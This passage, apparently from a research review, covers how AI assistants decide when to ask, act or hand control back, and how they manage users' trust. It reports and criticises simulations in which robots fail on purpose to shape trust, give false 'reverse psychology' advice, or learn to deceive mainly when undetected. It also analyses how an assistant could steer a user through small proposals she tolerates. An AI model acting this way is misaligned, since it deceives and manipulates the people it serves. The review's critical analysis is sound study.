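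These experiments counted the states in which Friday would ask, but some states come up much more often than others, so the number of questions a user receives in a typical week could follow a different pattern. The researchers also found that small errors in the costs made little difference near the values they had chosen, although larger changes could alter the policy greatly. The policy was least stable when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user.

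### Rules that the optimiser cannot break

Some users knew things the developers' estimates missed, for example that they would always answer in certain situations. The developers therefore let users add rules, which the researchers call safety constraints. A user could forbid Friday from entering a state or taking an action there, or require either. Some users told Friday never to move a meeting to lunchtime. If Friday had already told a user's colleagues whether she would attend a meeting, she could also make it ask her instead of acting on its own in the last five minutes before the meeting.

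Friday had to obey these rules even when breaking one would have raised expected value. It also had to avoid any action that could lead to a state where the rules allowed no action. Scerri and colleagues prove that Friday will never break a prohibition if it starts from a state that their algorithm marks as safe. The proof assumes that the MDP includes every situation Friday's actions could lead to, so it doesn't cover situations the developers forgot to model.

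Ten rules from different users, applied together to one MDP, eliminated 1,180 of its 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%. No single user was able or willing to write ten rules, and Friday still had many choices to make with all ten in place.

### Time-outs in today's agents

Coding agents commonly use time-outs like the one that caused trouble in 2000. In July 2026, a developer complained in *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* that Claude Code had answered its own question while he was still thinking. If a user didn't answer within 60 seconds, it picked an option and carried on, which is an H(1)A strategy. According to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Claude Code takes whichever option is selected in the dialog when the time runs out. The article recommends a longer limit, or none, for work involving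 important decisions.

Google's coding agent, Jules, shows the user a plan before it writes any code. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan itself, so what began as advice becomes delegation. In January 2026, Google added a second agent to check plans that don't need human approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. In the model above, a better fallback means a shorter wait. If Friday's decision were worth 8 instead of 6, Friday should wait 2 minutes instead of 4.

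Silence can also count as a refusal. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent has to ask before it switches modes, for example to plan. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, these requests expire after 15 seconds, and if the user is in another window, Cursor tells the agent that she rejected the switch. Treating silence as a refusal is safer when the proposed action could do harm, but here it could lead the agent to start work without a plan.

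Coding agents have less reason to hurry than Friday did, because nobody is waiting in a meeting room. If each minute an agent sits idle loses the user 0.1 and the other values stay the same, it should wait as long as she takes to reply, provided she is there. A time-out makes more sense if she may have left for the day. Suppose the chance of this is 50% at first. Each minute without a reply makes it more likely that she has gone, and after about ten minutes the chance that she is still there drops to one in eight. The expected gain from waiting another minute is then less than 0.1, so the agent should decide for itself.

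An agent can look for other signs that someone is there. The design in Joshi (2026), *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, counts a person as present only for work marked as started by that person. This is a rough guide, since people often start a long task and then walk away.

Other designs set no time limit on certain decisions. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent that waits as long as necessary for the user to reply when it needs permission or information. The scientific agent in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) has three levels of autonomy, and at every level it waits for a person to grant permission and confirm high-risk actions. It stays paused if an answer is ambiguous, because misreading an answer about an irreversible action can do far more harm than asking again. These requirements to wait resemble the rules that the Electric Elves' users could set, except that the developers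 chose them for everyone.

### Several agents waiting for one person

Scerri and colleagues modelled one decision at a time, but noted that a user who receives many questions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for a person with several AI agents, each missing one piece of information. An agent can search for the information, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

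In this model, an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. Suppose the person is available half the time and a search has a 50% chance of finding the missing information. With the costs in one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the person's answer half the time. An agent with one other step to complete should ask immediately and work on that step while the person answers. If the person is busy, it should search in the meantime and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. The person then answers 75% of the time, but the agent's overall costs are lower than if it had searched first. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

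Which question a user should answer first also depends on what else is waiting. Suppose one agent has an urgent question about a flight but a 75% chance of finding the answer in old emails. A second has a less urgent question about a hotel, with only a 10% chance of finding the answer. With the costs in another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user should answer the flight question first. If a third agent asks something that only she can answer, she should start with the hotel question instead, because the first agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free to help the third.

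Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. They also tested it with AI agents that carried out four purchasing tasks at a time for a scripted "human". When this human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored competition for the human's attention. The savings varied widely across the ten trials, and there were none when the human was always available and searching was expensive.

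These agents never act on a guess, so the model leaves out the time-outs that many real agents use. With time-outs, each extra question makes another more likely to time out. A Cursor user described a simple case in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*. The agent sometimes asked up to ten questions at once, and it carried on before the user had finished answering them.

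## Who should act at each step when either side may err or the user may refuse?

Friday asked its user about meetings because her decisions were usually better than its own, and it took decisions back mainly when time ran short. In other tasks, the user is better at some steps and the assistant at others. An automated car, for example, may drive more reliably than its owner on an empty road but less reliably on a crowded one. Some researchers add a separate program that decides who acts at each step. Others have the assistant propose every action and let the user refuse it.

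### A switch that assigns control

Transfer-of-control strategies deal with one decision at a time. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, study longer tasks, in which a switch chooses who acts at each step based on the current situation and who acted last. The chosen party then picks an action by its own policy, and the action changes the situation. The model is a two-layer MDP, in which one layer determines who acts and the other determines what happens as a result.

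The switch tries to minimise a single total for the whole team, so neither party's private interests enter into it:

Σ [c_e(s, a) + c_c(d) + c_x(d, d′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, d is whoever acts now and d′ is whoever acted one step earlier. The environment cost, c_e, covers what happens on the road, such as hitting something. The control cost, c_c, is the cost of giving control to d, such as a driver's effort. The switching cost, c_x, applies only when d and d′ differ.

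Suppose a user and her automated car are on the way to the airport, with these expected costs per minute, not counting handovers:

| Who drives | Clear road | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 1 | 5 |
| The user, including 1 for her effort | 3 | 4 |

If handovers carried no penalty, the machine should drive on clear roads and the user in heavy traffic. Suppose instead that each handover carries a penalty of 3, because the new driver needs time to take in the road, and that the car reaches a five-minute jam with a long clear road beyond it. If the machine is driving, it should carry on, because passing control to the user and back would add a penalty of 6 and save only 5. If the user is driving, she should also carry on, because she will have to hand over once in any case and waiting until after the jam saves 5.

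Who should drive therefore depends partly on who is already driving, because control should switch only when the other party's advantage is large enough, or lasts long enough, to make up for the handovers. With these numbers, the machine should give up control only for jams longer than six minutes. A user who is between two jams should give it up only if the clear stretch lasts more than three minutes.

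### Learning when to switch

If the switch had correct probabilities for each driver's actions and for the results of those actions, it could find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Balazadeh and colleagues assume it starts with neither and has to learn both over many trips. It counts how often each driver takes each action in each situation, and how often each action leads to each new situation. From these counts it estimates a range of plausible values for each probability, and the ranges narrow as the counts grow.

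Before each trip, the switch picks the policy that would perform best if the most favourable probabilities in those ranges were true. For example, a driver with few recorded minutes in heavy traffic might be excellent there, so the switch lets her drive. If she does badly, the new data lower its estimate of her skill.

Regret is the extra cost over all the trips, compared with a switch that used the best policy from the start. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

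L|S|√(|A|T)

where L is the number of steps in a trip, |S| the number of possible situations, |A| the number of actions and T the total number of steps. Because of the square root, four times as much driving at most doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on regret per step halves. In the long run, the switch gets close to the best policy. The bound guarantees little about the first few trips.

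For a single team, this guarantee is no better than that of UCRL2, a standard general-purpose learning algorithm. It is better when many teams use similar roads. The method keeps separate counts for drivers and roads, so a carmaker could pool what it learns about roads and still fit the switch to each driver. With ten teams, the part of the bound that concerns roads grows by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10.

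Balazadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that moves along three lanes for ten steps. The penalty is 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on roads without other cars. The "human" was a formula that estimated the penalty for each space ahead, with random errors, and steered towards the lowest. Over 20,000 trips, the switch learned to use the machine when there was little traffic and the human when there was more. In heavy traffic, it chose the human more often when human control and switching carried no penalty. Its regret was similar to that of UCRL2 with one team and much lower with ten.

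The switch learned a pattern that the designers had built in by training the machine for empty roads. No real person drove, and the model leaves out differences in reaction time, which could make a sudden handover dangerous. A driver who has just taken over may also drive worse than one who has been driving for ten minutes. The theory allows separate records for drivers who have just taken control, which would account for this but give the switch more to learn. Learning also requires giving a possibly worse driver some turns, which is harmless only in a simulation. A user who takes ten trips a year would never supply enough data alone.

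### A manager that waits for trouble

The system that decides who acts can also learn from results alone. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) trained a "manager" to choose which of two simulated agents should move next through a grid with walls. The manager learned only from where the agents ended up, whether they hit walls and the penalty for using each one. It did not see their individual moves or the rewards that had shaped their behaviour. It did better than a manager that chose at random, which is a weak standard.

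*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to driving but lets whoever is driving continue until the car goes too fast or gets too close to another vehicle. The manager then chooses again, and may choose the same driver. The manager receives a reward when the car reaches the destination and a penalty for each kind of violation, with weights of 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision.

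In the simulation, the car had to get through a junction without traffic lights while two other cars made almost no effort to avoid it. In one test, a simulated human driver at night could reliably detect only cars in the headlights, and an automated driver tended to miss cars of a certain colour. The manager's success rate was more than 54% higher on right turns and more than 175% higher on left turns than that of the better driver alone. The abstract gives up to 187% for this comparison, but in the results, 187% is the gain over a random manager.

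A 175% rise on left turns is possible only if the better driver succeeded less than 37% of the time alone, so the large gain came from combining two poor drivers with different weaknesses. When one driver had no trouble detecting other cars, the manager learned to rely on that driver, and the team did about as well as that driver would have alone.

Waiting for a violation keeps handovers rare, but the manager may step in too late. If a driver fails to brake, a crash may already be unavoidable by the time the car is too close. The manager can respond only by learning which driver to choose at earlier violations, if there are any.

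### Proposals that the user can override

In all these models, the switch can give the user control or take it away without her consent. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it might sometimes be better to let a person do the switching. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) gives the user the final decision. A "centaur" is a human and an AI acting as one. At each step, the AI proposes an action, and the user either allows it or incurs a penalty to override it with one of her own.

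Çelikok and colleagues assume that both work on the same task but may disagree about how it works or how much to value the future. They also assume that the user is optimistic about the AI and expects it to agree with her from the next step onwards. She then overrides a proposal only if

V − Q > c

where V is the value she expects from her own best action, Q the value she expects from the proposal and c the cost of overriding. A small disagreement is not worth her effort.

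In their main example, a user has asked an AI to help her eat healthily and to drive her to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From a distance, she believes she can resist, but at the door she would override the AI and stop. The AI does better by proposing a slightly longer route that avoids the shop.

To see why she changes her mind, suppose the vegan meal is worth 10 and the doughnut 6, and she divides each value by 1 plus the delay in minutes. This is hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards. At a junction, the shop is five minutes away and the restaurant eight. The doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1 and the meal 10/9, or about 1.1, so she prefers the meal. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, three minutes away, only 10/4 = 2.5, so she now prefers the doughnut.

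If overriding the AI carries a penalty of 1, she will take over at the shop, where she gains 3.5 by doing so. If the detour brings her to the restaurant in ten minutes instead of eight, she values that at 10/11, or about 0.9, when she is at the junction. Rejecting the detour there would gain her only 0.2, less than the penalty, so she allows it and gets the vegan meal. Although the detour is slower, it is the best plan that she will let the AI complete.

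With these numbers, the detour helps only if the penalty for overriding is between 0.2 and 3.5. Below 0.2, she rejects the detour and then stops for a doughnut. Above 3.5, she lets the AI drive past the shop, so no detour is needed. Çelikok and colleagues found the same three cases in simulations where the AI had to learn both the user's impatience and her penalty for overriding. When the penalty was medium, the AI first tried the short road, then learned to take the detour after the simulated user overrode it.

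In another simulation, the user greatly overestimated the risk of moving diagonally across a grid. The AI inferred her beliefs within about ten steps and proposed diagonal moves where she would allow them. Together they did better than the user alone or the user with an AI that ignored her likely overrides. When the researchers gave the AI the wrong beliefs and the user the right ones, the AI learned to avoid overrides by doing roughly what she would have done.

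The AI could not tell from its own model which of these two situations it was in. Overriding was a small burden for the user in both, so she could block most of the AI's mistakes in the second. If the burden had been greater, she would have allowed more of them.

### When the user doubts the evidence

A user and an AI can share all their goals and still disagree about what they have just observed. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that earns a reward for collecting good rocks. The AI trusts the rover's long-range sensor, but its human partner does not and wants to drive up to each rock before judging it.

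Suppose that a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the AI believes the sensor is right 95% of the time, while the human believes it is right only 60% of the time. After one favourable reading, the AI is 95% sure that the rock is good and the human is 60% sure. If the human will let the rover collect a rock only when at least 90% sure, the AI needs six favourable readings in a row to get permission. If each reading takes a minute and driving to the rock for a closer look takes four, then driving there, as the human wants, is quicker even if the AI is right about the sensor.

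### Advice that the user may not follow

An assistant that can only advise has even less control. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) models a user who follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise acts as she would have without it. A small example shows why the best plan for the task can be bad advice.

For the trip, suppose a direct flight is worth 0.5. A cheaper route with a tight connection is worth 1 if the user changes terminals as soon as she lands, and −1 if she doesn't. Without the assistant, she books the direct flight. The assistant could suggest the connection first and later suggest changing terminals quickly, but she might follow the first suggestion and ignore the second.

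Dieckow and Murena consider a user who chooses at random at the second step if she ignores the advice. The connection is then worth α on average, because she gains 1 when she follows the advice and breaks even otherwise. It beats the direct flight only if α is above 0.5. If she would always make the wrong choice when left alone, the connection is worth

α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1

This is more than 0.5 only if α is above 0.75. The table gives the value of recommending the risky plan from the start, allowing for the chance that she ignores the first suggestion and books the direct flight.

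| Chance of following each suggestion | User who would choose at random | User who would always err | Recommend the direct flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A user who would always err and follows half the suggestions does better with no assistant than with one that recommends the best plan, because she may follow the first step and then refuse the second. Delegating the second step, for example by letting the assistant book a car between the terminals, would remove that risk. An assistant could therefore ask her to agree to both steps before she books anything.

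Dieckow and Murena solve the general problem by treating the user's likely response as part of the environment. When the assistant suggests an action, the user takes it with probability α and otherwise follows her own policy. If the assistant has both α and her policy right, its best advice never leaves her worse off on average than no advice.

In practice, the assistant has to estimate both from what the user does. If she takes a suggested action, that is weak evidence that she follows suggestions, because she might have chosen the same action anyway. Suppose she would choose it on her own half the time, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to follow 20% or 80% of its suggestions. The probability that she follows 80% rises from 50% to 60% if she takes the suggested action, and falls to 20% if she does something else.

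In grid simulations where users followed 30% of suggestions or fewer, an assistant that learned in this way did much better than one that always recommended the best action for the task. Performance fell most when an assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would follow its suggestions. Dieckow and Murena also simulated a user who became less willing to follow advice over time. With this user, an assistant that could stay silent learned to save its suggestions for the situations that mattered most.

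Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, build this kind of change into the plan. Their MDP tracks the state of the task, who has the initiative and how responsive the person is. For example, a robot may need a person to steer it across a snowy bridge. If that person's attention is fading, the robot can wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, and its choice takes into account how engaged the person will be later. They leave proofs and experiments to a longer paper, so this one only outlines the method. The MDP's state includes the person's engagement, whereas models of trust have to infer a hidden variable.

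### What each approach needs to know about the user

| Approach | What it needs to know | How it finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Balazadeh and colleagues | How she acts in each situation, and what her effort and each handover cost | Counts of her actions, with costs set by the designer |
| Fuchs and colleagues | How well things go when she has control | Results of earlier trips |
| Çelikok and colleagues | What she believes and values, and how costly she finds it to override | Her past overrides, compared with a set of possible users |
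| Dieckow and Murena | How often she follows advice, and what she does otherwise | What she does after each suggestion |
| Shekhar and colleagues | How responsive she is, and how this changes | A model supplied by the designer |

A manager that learns from results doesn't need a model of how the user thinks, but it can't predict what she will do in a situation unlike any it has encountered. The models that predict refusals can plan for new situations, as long as the user resembles one the designer considered. In Çelikok and colleagues' simulations, the user always resembled one of these. Dieckow and Murena also tested a user who acted at random, and their assistant did about as well as one that ignored the user's habits. None of these papers includes a test with real users.

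An assistant may correctly predict that the user will refuse its advice without knowing why. Dieckow and Murena note that she may distrust the advice, misunderstand it, be unable to follow it or prefer something else. In their simulations, users were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others, but only reaching the target quickly counted as success. The assistant therefore treated a user's dislike of a landmark as an obstacle to work around. If a traveller avoids an airport because of a bad experience there, a plan that gets her through it anyway may not be a success for her.

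### Respecting a choice or steering it

Çelikok and colleagues require that the AI never remove any of the user's options. She can override every proposal, so in this sense the detour leaves her free. But they also describe the AI as nudging her towards better decisions, which is a form of steering. In the restaurant example, the case for steering her is strong because she chose the goal herself when she asked for help with eating healthily.

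But the model doesn't require the AI to explain the detour. The user allows it because the delay seems too small to argue about and she doesn't expect to be tempted later. If she would still allow it after hearing the reason, the AI loses nothing by telling her. Otherwise, it is relying on her not noticing the reason, and her permission means much less. Similarly, an assistant that recommends the direct flight because it expects her to ignore later advice could mention the cheaper route and what it requires. She might then follow the advice more reliably than the assistant predicted.

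The same rule would also help an assistant pursue aims of its own. If overriding leaves the user worse off by 1, she will allow any proposal that seems less than 1 worse than her own choice. Ten proposals in a row, each 0.9 worse, can leave her worse off by 9 by her own standards without a single override. Each time, she expects the assistant to agree with her from then on, so she never takes the whole series into account. An assistant that loses reward whenever she overrides it, as in Çelikok and colleagues' simulations, has a reason to look for proposals she will tolerate, whether or not she would have chosen them.

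Making it easier to override would limit this drift, but also limit how much the assistant can help. If the penalty for overriding were less than 0.2, the user in the restaurant example would turn down the detour and end up at the doughnut shop. She could keep both protections by approving the detour when she asks for help and keeping an easy override for everything else.

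## How does an assistant's conduct change the user's trust, and should it plan for that?

Whether a user overrides an assistant depends partly on what she has already seen it do. An assistant that plans several steps ahead therefore has reason to consider how each action will affect her trust as well as the task. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that does this. The robot shares its human partner's goals, so the partner has to judge its ability but not its intentions.

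### Trust as a hidden number

In the task, a person and a robot clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and moves the object herself. The team's reward depends on the object.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
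| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The person's trust is a number from 1 to 7 that the robot can't observe, which makes the problem a POMDP. At each step, the robot picks an object, the person responds, and the outcome changes her trust. Her response depends on b, her estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with that object:

b = S(γθ + η)

Here θ is her trust, γ and η are constants for each object, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. She lets the robot continue with probability

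S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

For the glass, the expression in brackets equals 12b − 9, so she will probably intervene unless b is above 0.75. She lets the robot continue 14% of the time if b is 0.6 and 86% of the time if b is 0.9. For a bottle, where failure does no harm, the same increase in b raises that percentage only from 65% to 71%.

Her trust then changes from θ to

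θ′ = αθ + β + random noise

where α and β depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or she intervened. The robot updates its estimate of θ from her choices. If she lets it take the glass, for instance, she probably trusts it.

Chen and colleagues estimated the constants from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and reported their trust after each object. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, while an intervention left it unchanged or slightly lower. Failure lowered trust more when it was high to begin with. People varied widely, and including trust in the model only slightly improved its fit to their choices.

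### Bottles before the wine glass

A robot that ignores trust takes the glass first because the glass is worth the most. Suppose the robot never fails, but the person thinks it has a 60% chance of moving the glass successfully at first and a 90% chance after she has watched it move three bottles. The chance that she lets it move the glass is then 0.14 at first and 0.86 after the bottles. Since the glass is worth 3, taking it first earns 0.14 × 3, or about 0.4, on average, while taking it last earns 0.86 × 3, or about 2.6. The robot loses little by starting with the bottles, because people usually let it move those even at first.

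Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches with 201 people online, who again watched videos, and with 20 people who worked beside a real robot. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. People intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often with the real robot. They intervened on the can 54% less often online and never with the real robot. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments, although the real-robot experiment had only ten people in each group.

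Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early outcomes affecting trust more than later ones. When someone let the trust-blind robot take the glass at the start, its success raised their trust enough to make up for the extra interventions. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the risky objects when people were ready to let it.

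The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so any doubts about it were mistaken. But moving three bottles is weak evidence that a robot can lift a wine glass, and a clumsier robot could have earned the same trust that way. Similarly, a travel assistant could book a few airport buses to win permission for the much harder job of rebooking a missed connection.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try earns an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should intervene. They also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 and let the robot fail on purpose.

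The best policy for the team starts with the can, to test the person's trust. If she intervenes, her trust is already low, and the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If she doesn't, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to make her more likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass. Failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 in reward. This is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that she leaves the glass to the robot by more than about 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the drop would have to be more than 38 points.

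A robot that maximises trust starts with the glass instead. The person trusts it least at the start, so she will probably intervene and never see it fail. If she does let it try, a failure at low trust does less damage than one later. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy's average reward was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy that sometimes failed on purpose.

Maximising trust is therefore different from calibrating it, and the reward-maximising policy doesn't fully calibrate it either. The deliberate failures make the person's trust more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles, which the robot can move well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent this difference, because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot. Pochampally and colleagues conclude from their study of OpenClaw that people calibrate trust by task rather than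 by agent.

The robot arm also couldn't speak. If it could have told the person that it usually drops glasses, and she had believed it and moved the glass herself, the team could have earned 2.9 (2 for the can and 0.9 for the bottles), far more than under either policy.

### Failures and requests for help

A robot can also avoid a likely failure by asking for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied how asking for help affects trust. Participants supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. It succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which had obstacles in the way. For each object, the robot either tried alone or asked the participant to steer its arm, and the participant could interrupt an attempt.

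The researchers modelled trust as either high or low and used the behaviour of 33 students, who each completed 71 trials, to estimate how it changed. The table gives the estimated chance that trust switched after each event.

| Event | Easy object: high to low | Easy object: low to high | Hard object: high to low | Hard object: low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
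| Robot failed | 71% | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Robot asked for help | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Failing at an easy task damaged trust more than failing at a hard one, and success repaired trust only when the task was hard. This makes sense if people learn most from results they didn't expect. But the estimates for low trust are very uncertain because the supervisors' trust was usually high. The 64% estimate has a standard error of 27 percentage points.

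Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a hard object may increase trust because the robot seems cautious. Their data don't establish this, since the estimated 13% has a standard error of 17 points and is almost the same as the 12% after a failed attempt. There is better evidence that asking does no harm when trust is already high, which is encouraging for an assistant that hands decisions back.

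The team earned 3 for each success, 1 when the robot asked for help, and nothing when the supervisor interrupted. It lost 4 when the robot failed. The researchers calculated from their estimates that the robot should never ask for help with easy objects, and should ask for help with a hard one unless it is more than about 73% sure that trust is high.

A simpler calculation gives the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Supervisors let the robot attempt hard objects without interrupting 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. An attempt is worth about 1.18 at high trust and 0.54 at low trust, while asking is worth 1, so trying is better than asking when the probability of high trust is above 0.73. The robot could have followed nearly the same rule without considering how its actions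 would affect future trust, as long as it could estimate the supervisor's current trust.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the first and 69 with the second, and people said they trusted the first more. The comparison doesn't show whether the first robot did better because it responded to trust or just because it asked more often. Testing a third robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have helped to separate the two explanations.

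### Trust that changes slowly and carries over

The robots in these studies did one kind of job, but people use the same AI assistant for many. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer without seeing its answer first. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

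Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten results. After one mistake, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to 6/11, or about 55%. A typical participant would lower it to about 57%.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start afresh with each task. That may be too strict, because someone who doesn't know how an AI works could reasonably take good grammar as weak evidence of good planning. But such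 evidence was misleading in this experiment, because the AI was worst at grammar and best at questions about pictures.

People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in themselves. An assistant that begins with easy jobs can therefore gain permission to do harder ones before showing it can do them. If it then does badly, the user may take too long to notice. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how reliable an assistant is at each kind of task, and how few results that figure is based on.

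### Responding when trust is too high or too low

An assistant can also try to improve the decisions that result from people's trust without trying to change the trust itself. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Participants took advice from the AI rather than delegating to it. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final one. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

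Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. When trust was 4 or lower, the researchers therefore had the AI explain why its answer might be right, and when trust was 9 or 10, they had it explain why its answer might be wrong.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced mistaken rejections by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced mistaken acceptance by 10% to 23%. When the AI gave supporting explanations every time, they worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse overall. People may have seen so many convincing explanations for wrong answers that they stopped finding the explanations useful.

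A ten-second pause before people could accept an answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers showed a message that the AI was thinking for ten seconds. This was a small deception, because the AI did no extra thinking, and it didn't help.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. When people's trust was very high or very low, their accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. But in every experiment, participants told the AI how much they trusted it. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the results of earlier questions, the best of their five methods correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. An assistant that relied on such estimates could easily give a sceptical user more reasons to doubt it.

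The system also responded to high trust whether or not it was excessive. Someone who gives a very reliable assistant a trust rating of 9 may be right, and counterarguments could then lead her away from good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems could compare the user's trust with the assistant's accuracy.

### Reverse psychology

The objection to planning for trust is that an assistant that predicts and changes a user's trust is manipulating her. In some simulations, manipulation is the best policy even though the assistant has no goals of its own. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a human partner on whether to wear heavy protective gear. The partner follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust. Otherwise, she either decides for herself or does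 the opposite of what the robot advises.

Suppose her trust is 0.3, she does the opposite of any advice she rejects, and the robot has detected a threat. She will wear the gear 30% of the time if the robot tells her to and 70% of the time if it tells her not to, so false advice protects her better. When she discovers the threat, her trust falls further, which makes her easier to steer at the next site. In this model, a trust level of 0.1 is nearly as useful to the robot as one of 0.9. When the robot instead assumed that its partner would make her own decision, it had no reason to give false advice.

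Guo and colleagues added a reward for advice that turned out to be correct. The reward started high and shrank at each site. This led the robot to give honest advice in most situations early on, but it still gave false advice to a distrustful partner at the last site, where there was no future trust to gain. When trust started high, the reward had almost no effect on the team's results. When trust started low and the partner did the opposite of what she was told, the team's average losses rose from 768 to 833. But when the robot wrongly assumed she would do the opposite and she instead made her own decisions, its more honest advice reduced average losses from 809 to 763.

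A similar remedy had a worse side effect in *ToP-ToM* (2023), by Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi. They simulated a card game in which a robot knows whether an opponent has cheated and advises a player on whether to make an accusation. If the player makes one, the cards are revealed and show whether the advice was right. Otherwise, the cards stay face down and the player doesn't find out.

A robot rewarded only for winning successfully used reverse psychology 3,484 times when the cards would reveal the deception and 454 times when they wouldn't. Yu and colleagues then rewarded it for maintaining trust whenever trust was low. The exposed cases fell to 192, but the hidden ones rose to 1,468. They present this as a good balance between trust and performance, but the robot had learned to deceive the player mainly when she couldn't find out. An assistant with interests of its own would have even more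 reason to learn this.

Neither study involved real people, and Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology only between humans. The simulations show what a planner will do if its designers assume that distrustful users do the opposite of what it recommends, but not how often real users do so. Rewarding trust was a poor substitute for requiring honest advice, since a false recommendation that nobody discovers doesn't damage trust.

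### When planning for trust becomes manipulation

An assistant affects the user's trust whether or not it plans to. The robot that planned without considering trust and reached for the wine glass first also changed what people thought of it, and often alarmed them needlessly. So planning for trust can't be wrong simply because it influences the user.

One way to identify manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if the user knew about it. The robot could say that it was starting with the bottles so that she could see how it moved, and most people would probably still find this reassuring. Failing with the bottles on purpose doesn't pass this test, because if she knew the failures were deliberate, she would learn nothing from them about the robot's ability. False advice and a false message about thinking don't pass it either, because each works only on someone who believes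 it is sincere.

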